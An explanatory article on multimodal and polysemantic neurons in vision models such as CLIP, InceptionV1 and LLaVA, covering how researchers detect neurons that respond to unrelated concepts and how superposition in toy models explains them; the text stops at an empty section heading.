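# Multimodal neurons in vision models and weight constraints meant to prevent them

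## What is a multimodal neuron?

A multimodal neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that activates for inputs that look very different from one another. Researchers use the term in two ways. Some mean a neuron that responds to one concept in several forms, such as a photograph of a person, a drawing of that person and the person's written name. A clearer name for this is *cross-modal neuron*. Others mean a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts, such as cats and cars, which is usually called a *polysemantic neuron*, from the Greek for "many meanings". Polysemantic neurons are a problem for interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, because the simplest way to interpret a network is to give each neuron a label, and this fails when a neuron responds to unrelated concepts. A recurring suggestion is to constrain the network's weights during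 training so that polysemantic neurons do not form.

### What a neuron computes

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer put out, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number, the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ has the activation

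a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a set of course notes, gives an example with three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and no bias. The first neuron has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. A second neuron in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its weighted sum is about −3.02, so its activation is zero. A bias sets how much input a neuron needs before it activates. With a bias of −0.7, the first neuron's activation would also be zero.

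A network stores what it has learned in its weights and biases. Training runs the network on many examples, measures its errors with a single number called the loss, and changes every weight a little in whichever direction lowers that number. Nobody decides in advance what each neuron should represent.

Networks for images often use convolutional layers, in which a neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Its output is a map with one activation per position. Some researchers call the whole map a channel and reserve "neuron" for a single position in it, but the interpretability papers that Feucht and Bau teach mostly use "neuron" for the whole channel. "Unit" means the same thing.

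A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's head. Later layers build their features from those in earlier layers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced this process in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image classifier that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. One of its curve detectors receives input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer through a five-by-five grid of weights. The weights from simple detectors of a similar orientation are positive along a curve-shaped arc, so a short stretch of curve anywhere on that arc raises the activation. The weights from detectors of the opposite orientation are negative and lower the activation. In a later layer, a car detector combines wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top.

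*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) had already presented pictures of what activates the units of the same network, and its appendix goes through them layer by layer. The first layers it covers contain textures. Dog eyes and bookshelves appear in layer 4a, wheels and palm trees in 4c, and dog snouts and snake heads in 4d. The first neurons that react to several unrelated concepts also appear in 4d.

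A neuron "responds to" dog heads, or "fires" for them, if its activation is large and positive when the picture contains a dog's head and small for most other pictures. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines firing this way. Responses vary in strength. For example, InceptionV1's curve detectors fire strongly for clean curves in the right orientation and moderately for imperfect or slightly rotated ones. Any list of what a neuron responds to therefore depends on the activation threshold and the pictures used to test it.

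### One concept in several forms

The idea that a single cell might represent a single familiar thing comes from neuroscience. According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, in the 1960s Lettvin imagined a "grandmother cell" that responds to the sight of one's grandmother, and Konorski proposed similar "gnostic" cells. Both ideas were hard to test until researchers could record from single cells in human patients.

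Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, studied eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could find where their seizures began. In a first session, a patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures triggered responses, and in a later session showed three to eight different views of each of those subjects. Over 21 sessions they recorded 993 units. About a third were single cells, and the rest were "multi-units", clusters of cells whose signals the recording could not separate. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to a particular person, building, animal or object across its different views. A unit counted among the 51 only if its firing distinguished the pictures of that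 subject from all the others better than it distinguished any of 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures from the rest.

The best-known case is a single unit in the hippocampus of one patient. It fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry in costume as Catwoman and the letters of her name, but not for pictures of Catwoman that did not show Berry. A multi-unit in another recording fired for both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. It also fired for the words "Sydney Opera". Responses to written names were rare, with only eight of the 132 responsive units firing for both an individual and the individual's name. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes later recordings in which a cell fired for pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her name, both written and spoken.

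These results did not show that each concept has its own cell. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. Six of the eight were multi-units, so their recordings could have combined two neighbouring cells that each responded to one subject, but the other two were single cells. Quian Quiroga and colleagues also noted that they could show a patient only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures in about half an hour, yet still found some that activated the cells. This suggests that each cell has other, untested triggers. Feucht and Bau report that Gabriel Kreiman, a co-author of the 2005 paper, has since come to doubt this line of work.

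*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021) described artificial neurons of this sort in CLIP, a model from OpenAI. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It describes two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a text. Within each batch of pairs, training makes the lists for an image and its own text more alike, and the lists for every mismatched image and text less alike.

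Goh and colleagues studied only the image side of CLIP, so when a neuron responds to a word, the word appears as pixels in the picture. Their lead example is neuron 244 in the next-to-last layer of a mid-sized CLIP model. It fires for photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, for comic-book drawings of the character and spider-themed icons, and for an image of the text "spider". They compare this neuron with the Halle Berry cell and with unit 483 of InceptionV1, a general detector of people that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. They meant the term "multimodal" to capture the difference between unit 483 and neuron 244.

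The match with the Halle Berry neuron is looser than it looks in the side-by-side display. A spider and a man in a costume share a name and a theme, but it is debatable whether they make up one concept. Goh and colleagues think of such neurons as something like topics, which cover things that tend to come up together, rather than as single objects. They studied a neuron for Donald Trump most closely, sorting about 650 images by hand. Of the images that drove it to more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. It also fired, more weakly, for Mike Pence, a politician who had worked closely with him. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares the responses of such a neuron to a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak. Brain cells may be similar in this respect, since the cell famous for responding to the actress Jennifer Aniston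 also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

It is not very surprising that CLIP has cross-modal features. A caption names a person or a topic and leaves out most of what the picture looks like, so an image network that has to match captions needs features at the same level of abstraction. Feucht makes this point in the course notes and therefore finds it odd to present the results as a parallel to the brain. On this view, the surprising part is that some of the features sit in one neuron each. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues, 2021) supports the parallel. It compared networks with brain scans and found that models of images and text together matched activity in the hippocampus better than models of images or text alone. However, these scans pool the activity of very many cells, so they cannot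 show what a single cell does.

Later work on models that handle both images and text kept the term. In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) studied neurons associated with particular nouns and found that their activation is concentrated on the part of the image that shows what the noun names.

### Unrelated concepts in one neuron

In statistics, a distribution is multimodal if it has more than one peak, or mode. Some neurons are multimodal in this sense too. Suppose someone arranged all possible images so that those with related content were close together, and plotted a neuron's activation as height. The Trump neuron would have one broad peak, while other neurons would have two or three peaks far apart, with flat ground between them. This distinction holds only if the images are arranged by meaning. If they were arranged by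 appearance, a photograph of Halle Berry and the letters of her name would also be far apart, so every cross-modal neuron would have several peaks.

Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, use "multimodal neuron" in roughly this way, for a neuron that contributes strongly to the recognition of more than one concept. In VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier, they found that neuron 199 of a late layer contributes to both "bird" and "car". A bird detector they built on that layer's activations picked out the wheels of cars. But they also apply the term to neurons that "mammal" and "bird" share, and to one that contributes to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", which are clearly related in meaning. "Polysemantic" is the more usual word when the concepts are unrelated. A neuron with only one concept is *monosemantic*.

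The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 (4e:55). In 2017, *Feature Visualization* described it as responding to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Olah and colleagues later gave its triggers as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The car fronts are unrelated to the other two triggers, which are both parts of cats.

Goh and colleagues concluded that neuron 4e:55 computes "cat or car". They considered whether it might instead have a single meaning, two shiny round things side by side, since headlights can look a little like eyes. They rejected this explanation. When researchers generate images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible, some contain a complete cat's head with whiskers and others contain the chrome and corners of a car, details that a detector of paired round lights would not need.

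A neuron can respond to both cats and cars with just two inputs, one that is 1 when there is a cat and one that is 1 when there is a car, each with a weight of 1, and a bias of −0.5. With neither in the picture, the total is −0.5 and the activation is zero. With only one of them, the activation is 0.5. A neuron that differs only in what its inputs represent can detect a single kind of object. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found separate pathways for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right, and later units that respond to both. If the two inputs in the example stand for left-facing and right-facing heads, the same weights and bias produce a detector of dog heads in either pose.

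Olah and colleagues call any unit that responds to several distinct cases "multifaceted", and count polysemantic units as a special case. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models by Wes Gurnee and coauthors, separates the two instead. A neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons is "faceted", because all three are cutlery, while one that fires for dice and poetry is polysemantic. Gurnee and coauthors acknowledge that this distinction is subjective, since nobody has defined what it means for two things to share a meaning. Vision models have many borderline cases. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* mentions responses to both satellite dishes and sombreros, which are unrelated but similar in shape. A neuron for that shape has one meaning in visual terms but two in everyday terms. Some recent definitions are looser still. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons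 with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) describe polysemantic neurons as responding to multiple features that are only "sometimes unrelated". Counts of polysemantic neurons therefore depend heavily on the definition used. Unit 4e:55 is a useful example because it is polysemantic under almost any reasonable definition.

"Polysemantic" describes how a neuron behaves without explaining why. One explanation is superposition, in which features overlap so that a network can represent more of them than it has neurons.

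### Neurons that are both

A single neuron can be both cross-modal, responding across forms, and polysemantic, responding to concepts that don't belong together. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) examines neurons in LLaVA 1.5, a model that takes a picture and a written prompt and answers in text. The text enters the network as text rather than as pixels in a picture. The model splits both image and text into small pieces called tokens, and every neuron has an activation for each token. Xu and colleagues ran about 23,000 images with detailed descriptions through the model and, for each of its 352,256 neurons, kept the 50 examples with the highest activation. They counted an example as multi-modal if the neuron was highly active on more than a handful of image tokens and on several text tokens. By this measure, about 5.5% of the neurons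 had a probability above 80% of being multi-modal, and the clearest cases were more common in the later layers.

One of these neurons fires for airplanes and airports, both in the image and in the words. Another fires strongly for donuts and for carrots, again in both. Xu and colleagues class the airplane neuron as monosemantic and the donut-and-carrot neuron as polysemantic, which makes four combinations with the two InceptionV1 units:

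| | One concept | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Images only** | Dog-head unit in InceptionV1 | Unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1: cats and cars |
| **Images and text** | LLaVA neuron for airplanes and airports | LLaVA neuron for donuts and carrots |

The examples in the bottom row are less clear-cut than those in the top row. Xu and colleagues concede that "airplane" and "airport" could count as two concepts or as the single concept of aviation. The same doubt applies to their other example, since donuts and carrots are both food.

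Some CLIP neurons are harder to explain away. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined" because their concepts seem to share one superficial feature, presumably spelling in the first case, and otherwise differ. They do not rule out coincidence. In a sample of 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer, they could interpret 38, judged nine to be polysemantic with recognisable parts, and could make no sense of the other three. The sample is small and the judgements are their own, but it shows that a network with many cross-modal neurons can also have a fair number of polysemantic ones.

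If a cross-modal neuron fires for both a thing and its written name, a model can mistake the name for the thing. Goh and colleagues laid the word "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI reported that a string of dollar signs activates a finance neuron, and that forcing this neuron to fire can make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. These errors make the model less reliable, but the neurons can still be labeled, and a cross-modal neuron with one meaning is about as easy to interpret as a dog-head detector. The weight constraints that researchers have proposed are aimed at polysemantic neurons. Olah and colleagues expressed the hope behind these constraints in 2020, when they suggested that it might be possible to train networks "to not exhibit polysemanticity in the first place".

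## How can one tell that a neuron responds to unrelated concepts?

Showing that a weight constraint prevents polysemantic neurons requires a way to recognise them. Researchers mostly look at which dataset images activate a neuron most, generate images that activate it, and change parts of an image to see how its activation changes. Recent papers also turn this evidence into numerical scores to compare whole networks.

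### The images that activate a neuron most

The simplest test is to run a large set of images through the network, record one neuron's activation for each, and look at the images that activate it most. In a convolutional network, researchers can also crop each image around the position where the activation is strongest. *DUNE* (2026) describes the same procedure for vision transformers, which split an image into patches and give every neuron an activation for each patch. If the top crops show dogs, violins and oceans, as in an example from *DUNE*, the neuron is probably polysemantic.

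Such lists contain some odd combinations. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several that Dreyer and colleagues found in 2024 in ResNet-50, another image classifier. One neuron fired for lipstick and wild boars, another for hedge mazes and toy terriers, and a third for clock faces, combination locks and tall birds. Clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with marks around the edge, so perhaps only the birds are unrelated to the others.

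A list of the images that activate a neuron most strongly can miss its weaker responses. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit that responds to flowers although none of its top nine images contains any. Another unit's top nine images are all human faces, but the unit also responds to the faces of a cat and a lion. Longer lists can reveal more of these responses. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) asked an AI model to judge whether each neuron was monosemantic (had a single meaning), and gave it between two and 50 top images per neuron. The model judged fewer neurons monosemantic when it was given more images, though the decline began to level off at around 20 images. Even a long list cannot reveal a response to something that is not in the dataset.

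The images that activate a neuron most strongly also contain things it doesn't respond to. If they all show dogs on grass, we cannot tell from the images alone whether the neuron responds to the dogs or the grass.

### Images made to activate a neuron

Feature visualization deals with this problem by generating an image from scratch. For every pixel, a computer can calculate whether a small change would raise or lower the neuron's activation. It starts from random noise, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. In symbols, each step replaces the image x with

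x + η · ∂a/∂x,

where a is the neuron's activation and η is a small step size. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the activation.

The plain procedure produces noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the neuron strongly but don't resemble anything recognizable. *Feature Visualization* reviews the remedies, such as penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or randomly shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps. Stronger remedies give more realistic images but make it harder to tell which parts come from the network and which from the remedy.

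A further problem matters more for polysemantic neurons. Each run usually ends in one image, which may show only one of the things that activate the neuron. *Feature Visualization* therefore generates several images at once and rewards them for being different. For each image a, the method builds a table G_a. The entry in row i and column j is the activation of channel i times the activation of channel j, summed over all positions, so the table records which features occur together. The diversity term is

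C = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} cos(G_a, G_b),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two tables with the same pattern and lower for tables that differ. The computer then maximises the activation and C together.

The extra images can suggest that a unit responds to one shared feature or to several unrelated concepts. For unit 143 in layer 4a of InceptionV1, a single generated image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The diverse set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. Real images confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. Dogs and the spoon seem to be unrelated concepts, but they share this texture. For unit 4e:55, in contrast, the diverse set showed cats, foxes and cars.

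*Feature Visualization* warns that the diversity term can add unrelated details, such as eyes, or make the generated images differ in unnatural ways. A second object in these images is therefore weak evidence that the neuron responds to that object, unless real images of it also activate the neuron.

### Why 4e:55 is a clear case

To show that unit 4e:55 is polysemantic, one has to rule out a single subtle property that cats and cars share. The whiskers and chrome in the generated images are evidence against such a property, as are the furry legs that Olah and colleagues found there. The real images are further evidence, since both cats and cars are among those that strongly activate the unit. This also makes it unlikely that the generated cars are an artefact of the diversity term. The generated images make it unlikely that the unit responds to roads or some other usual background of cars.

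This evidence is good but consists mostly of pictures that people have interpreted. Olah and colleagues offer a longer list of checks, illustrated with curve detectors. Besides using generated and real images, they draw artificial curves and measure the response to each. They rotate real images and watch the activation pass from one detector to the next. They also read the incoming weights to see how the network builds the detector, look at which later neurons use its output, and rebuild it by setting the weights by hand. The incoming weights are especially useful for finding a second meaning, because a separate cause should show up as a separate group of strong weights. They saw no sign of a second meaning in the curve detectors, although many small weights remained unexplained.

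Even together, these checks cannot rule out a second stimulus that is rare or causes only weak firing, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that a neuron is monosemantic is therefore much harder than finding one good counterexample to show that it is polysemantic, because one would have to search through everything the neuron might respond to. The same difficulty applies to any claim that a constraint has removed polysemantic neurons.

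### Clusters and swapped patches

No one can inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons this way. Gupta and Kumar tried to automate the work with their Polysemanticity Index. For each neuron they collect the 50 image patches with the highest activations. CLIP, the model of images and captions, turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, such that patches with similar content get similar embeddings. An algorithm then divides the patches into between two and five clusters, and three scores describe the result:

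- **S, separation.** For each patch, a is its average distance to the others in its cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The patch scores (b − a) / max(a, b), so a patch with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 scores 0.75. S is the average over all patches.
- **Q, match with labels.** This is 1 if the clusters correspond exactly to the dataset's own classes and 0 if they have nothing to do with them.
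- **D, ease of naming.** CLIP compares the average of each cluster with 1,602 written phrases. D is the average gap between the best match and the second best.

Neat clusters can arise by chance, so Gupta and Kumar compare each score with the scores of 20 scrambled versions of the data. They convert the difference into a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The index is the product of the three converted scores:

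PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂.

A neuron at chance level on all three gets 0.5³ = 0.125. Gupta and Kumar applied the index to ResNet-50 and found that the median neuron in the last block of layers scored higher than three quarters of the neurons in the block before it. One high-scoring neuron had top patches that were split about evenly between column-like structures and foliage. A neuron that responded to dog faces scored lower.

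These results call for caution for several reasons. To scramble the data for S, Gupta and Kumar rotate all 50 embeddings together. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the scrambled data should have the same clusters as the real data, and S should never beat chance. Yet they report that S alone separates real neurons from scrambled ones perfectly. They also give two different figures for how often a real neuron outscores a scrambled one on the full index, 99% in one place and 60% in another. The ranking of neurons is also unstable. With 40 patches instead of 50, its correlation with the original ranking is only 0.42.

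A more basic problem with the formula is that it doesn't check whether the clusters' names differ. D measures whether each cluster has an obvious name. A neuron whose top patches split into dog faces from the front and dog faces from the side could therefore score well, because the patches form tidy groups even though the groups are related.

Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring neurons by editing images that activated them. For each neuron, they replaced the patch where its activation peaked and measured the change. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range, while a patch chosen for an unrelated neuron lowered it. Pasting the same-cluster patch elsewhere in the image hardly changed the activation at the original position, so the effect did not come merely from editing the image.

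However, a patch from the neuron's other cluster also lowered the activation. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, it should stay active when a car replaces a cat. Gupta and Kumar take the drop as a sign that the neuron is sensitive to one particular prototype, but if anything it is evidence against two independent causes of activation. The neuron may still respond to both concepts if the second cluster activates it less strongly, or if a car has less effect in a cat's surroundings. A fairer test would be to paste patches from both clusters into the same plain background and check that each activates the neuron far more than a random patch does.

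### The monosemanticity score and its user study

Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, avoid clusters altogether. Their monosemanticity score (MS) is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the neuron. They first rescale the neuron's activations so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With ã_n for the rescaled activation on image n and s_nm for the similarity of images n and m, the score is

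MS = Σ ã_n ã_m s_nm / Σ ã_n ã_m,

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. The similarities come from a separate image model, usually DINOv2, and are cosine similarities between its embeddings.

Suppose a dataset has five images: two cats, two cars and a tree. The two cats have a similarity of 0.8, as do the two cars, and every other pair has 0.1. A neuron with an activation of 1 for both cats and 0 for the rest gives weight to only one pair, so its score is 0.8. A second neuron has activations of 1 for the cats, 0.5 for the cars and 0 for the tree:

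| Pairs | Number of pairs | Weight of each | Similarity | Total weight | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and cat | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Car and car | 1 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Cat and car | 4 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Tree and any other | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron's score is 1.2 / 3.25, or about 0.37. If its activation for the cars were only 0.1, the score would rise to about 0.60, so a weak second response still counts, but less than a strong one.

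To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two grids, each holding the 16 images that most activated one neuron, and asked which grid looked more focused on a single thing. Each of the 1,000 questions received three answers from a pool of 71 participants, and the majority answer agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 56.6%, little better than chance, when the two neurons' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

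This is the best human check of any of these measures, but it provides little evidence about ordinary neurons. Many of the neurons in the study came from sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features, and these score far higher than the original neurons. The preprint *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports in its appendix that the best and worst of CLIP's own neurons both score 0.01 in every layer tested. Any two of them therefore differ by less than 0.1, and people's judgments barely agree with the score when the difference is that small.

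These scores are more likely due to the rescaling than to all the neurons being equally specific. Pach and colleagues take CLIP's activations from a running total to which its layers add their results. No ReLU sets these numbers to zero, so a typical image may end up near the middle of the scale. Suppose a perfect koala detector were tested on 1,000 images, with 20 koalas at 1 and nearly all the other images at 0.5. The pairs of koalas would have only about 0.15% of the total weight, so the score would be close to the average similarity of random images. A score of 0.01 is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is polysemantic.

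### How common are polysemantic neurons?

There is no agreed figure for the share of neurons in vision models that are polysemantic. Goh and colleagues inspected 50 CLIP neurons by hand and found that nine were polysemantic. Dravid and colleagues, in the most thorough recent study, examined much larger models and found a trend rather than a single rate.

One study separates neurons that recur across separately trained models from neurons that do not. To find the recurring ones, it runs the same 50,000 images through two models and correlates the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated neuron. Dravid and colleagues call matched neurons "Rosetta neurons". The study then takes five sets of 100 Rosetta neurons and five sets of 100 other neurons from each model. For each neuron, it shows GPT-5.4 the 20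 images that activate the neuron most, with maps of where it fires, and GPT-5.4 decides whether a single visual feature explains all 20.

In larger models, GPT-5.4 classifies a larger share of the Rosetta neurons as monosemantic, but a smaller share of the other neurons. This holds for OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and image-generating diffusion models. Rosetta neurons also make up a smaller share of all neurons in larger models, because their number grows only as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. From the smallest to the largest vision models in the study, the total grows about fifteenfold, from 40,000 to 600,000, which implies that the number of Rosetta neurons grows only fourfold to sevenfold. Larger vision models therefore probably have a higher overall share of polysemantic neurons.

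To test GPT-5.4 as a judge, Dravid and colleagues gave it ten new images per neuron and asked it to pick out the five that activated the neuron strongly. It sorted 79% of the images correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that it can usually identify what a neuron responds to, but not whether it correctly judges if a neuron has one meaning or several. The instructions also allowed a shared texture or pattern to count as one feature even if it had no obvious name, which probably lowers the count of polysemantic neurons.

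The choice of measure can reverse how models rank. *CBM-Bench* (2026) compares concept bottleneck models, which classify images through a layer of units meant to represent recognisable concepts. One of its measures is concept polysemanticity entropy. *CFM* (2026) explains that this measure uses an AI model to list the concepts in the image regions where a unit fires. By this measure, all the models are polysemantic, and CFM and MSAE are among the worst. The same two are the best by a second measure, based on whether a unit's images form separate visual clusters. With a strict threshold for separating clusters, every model looks monosemantic. *CFM* adds that the entropy measure is unreliable for ordinary vision transformers, because the places where their neurons fire often do not line up with the objects in the image.

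### Unrelated according to whom?

These disagreements reflect a more general objection that whether concepts are "unrelated" depends on who is judging. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the relevant category is mammals and two if it is species. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that a network's concepts need not correspond to any human category. If so, a neuron that looks polysemantic to people might detect a single thing that we have no word for.

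Neurons in language models can also seem to respond to unrelated concepts when they are detecting something as simple as a word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons in GPT-2 that detect a particular word. A neuron for the word "bank", for example, would fire in sentences about rivers and in sentences about money. Measures of polysemanticity flag such neurons because the contexts are unrelated, but the word itself is their only trigger. About two thirds of the word detectors fired regardless of the word's sense, and only 0.1% responded clearly more to one sense.

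Researchers can compare groups of neurons without a perfect definition of "monosemantic". Dravid and colleagues do not claim to have settled what the term means, and use their judge only for such comparisons. This works if the judge makes similar mistakes for both groups. Testing a weight constraint this way requires the same images, judge and threshold for the constrained network and the ordinary one. Even then, a constraint that shifted neurons from objects to textures could change the number of neurons judged monosemantic simply because textures are harder for the judge to recognise.

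In the user study, people and the monosemanticity score agree when the difference is large, which is some evidence that the judgement is not arbitrary. The appendix to *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* shows that agreement with people stays about the same when CLIP replaces DINOv2 as the source of similarities. But the replacement raises the average score of CLIP's original neurons from about 0.01 to 0.48, so scores from different image models are not comparable. Gupta and Kumar's naming score D is less robust, with a correlation of only 0.21 between two versions of CLIP's text model. The choice of model probably matters most for cross-modal neurons. A photograph of a spider and the written word "spider" look nothing alike, so a model trained only on images may treat them as unrelated, while CLIP learned from captions that connect the two.

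A stronger reply is based on how later layers use the neuron. The incoming weights can't show whether the concepts are unrelated, because a neuron for dog heads in two poses also has two separate causes. Unit 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, but InceptionV1 has to give them different labels, so its later layers must use other neurons to tell them apart. The network therefore treats cats and cars as different things, however similar a human judge or an embedding model rates them. If the later layers treated both the same way, one could argue that the network has a single category for them.

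## Why do networks form such neurons?

A network trained to tell cats from cars can still form a neuron that responds to both. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so some features have to share a neuron. Another possibility is that two features landed on the same neuron by chance early in training and stayed there. If neurons are scarce, a weight constraint that prevents sharing forces the network to drop some features, which will probably lower its accuracy. If the sharing is an accident, preventing it might not reduce accuracy.

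### More features than neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the first explanation in networks small enough to understand completely. They used artificial data because nobody has a full list of the features in a real network. Each input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. If S is high, the feature is sparse, so most inputs don't contain it. Many features of photographs are also sparse. For example, most positions in most pictures don't show a dog's head.

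The network squeezes the n features through a smaller number m of hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Its column i, written W_i, gives the effect of feature i on each hidden unit. One can picture it as an arrow in a space with m dimensions, the feature's direction. Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, so the network estimates feature i by measuring how far h extends along the arrow W_i. Training minimises the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance I_i of the feature:

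L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)².

Features with perpendicular arrows do not affect each other's estimates, but a space with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular arrows. Any further feature must overlap with others, so its presence changes their estimates, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. In a network without the ReLU, representing an extra feature always adds more error through interference than it removes, so the best solution keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU makes some interference harmless. If two arrows point in opposite directions, the presence of one feature pushes the estimate of the other below zero, and the ReLU resets it to zero. Errors then occur only when both features are present at once, which is rare if both are sparse.

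The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work it out for features that are either 0 or 1, each present with probability p independently of the other. With W = [1, −1] and no bias, the hidden unit holds h = x₁ − x₂, and the two estimates are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h):

| x₁, x₂ | h | Estimates | Squared error | Probability |
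|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | p² |

With sharing, the average error is 2p². If the unit instead stores only the first feature and the network always outputs zero for the second, the average error is p, so sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. For features present in one input out of 100, the errors are 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it. The unshared unit does slightly better if the network outputs the second feature's average value instead of zero. That lowers the error to p(1 − p) and the break-even point to p = 1/3, which makes little difference for rare features. The ReLU is essential. Shi and colleagues show that without it, the best possible readout leaves half the variation in each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

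Training finds solutions like this one. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of different importance and two hidden units. When every feature was always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their arrows arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so each feature adds about 0.31 of its strength (the cosine of 72 degrees) to its neighbours' estimates. A negative bias can remove this interference, but it also lowers the estimates of features that are present.

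Whether a particular feature shares also depends on its importance. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the hidden units as a budget and measure the part of it that feature i uses:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)².

This capacity is 1 for an arrow perpendicular to all others and 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, and the capacities of all features add up to at most m. Scherlis and colleagues calculated the best way to spend the budget in a toy model whose units square their input instead of applying a ReLU. The most important features each get a whole dimension, a middle group shares, and the network ignores the rest. A feature of importance v belongs to the middle group if

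2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ,

where λ is the importance above which a feature gets a dimension to itself. The number k is the kurtosis, which is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. For a normal distribution k is 3, and no feature shares. A feature that is zero 95% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to be positive or negative by a fixed amount, has k = 20. Features then share if their importance is between about 0.1λ and λ.

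### Sharing among real neurons

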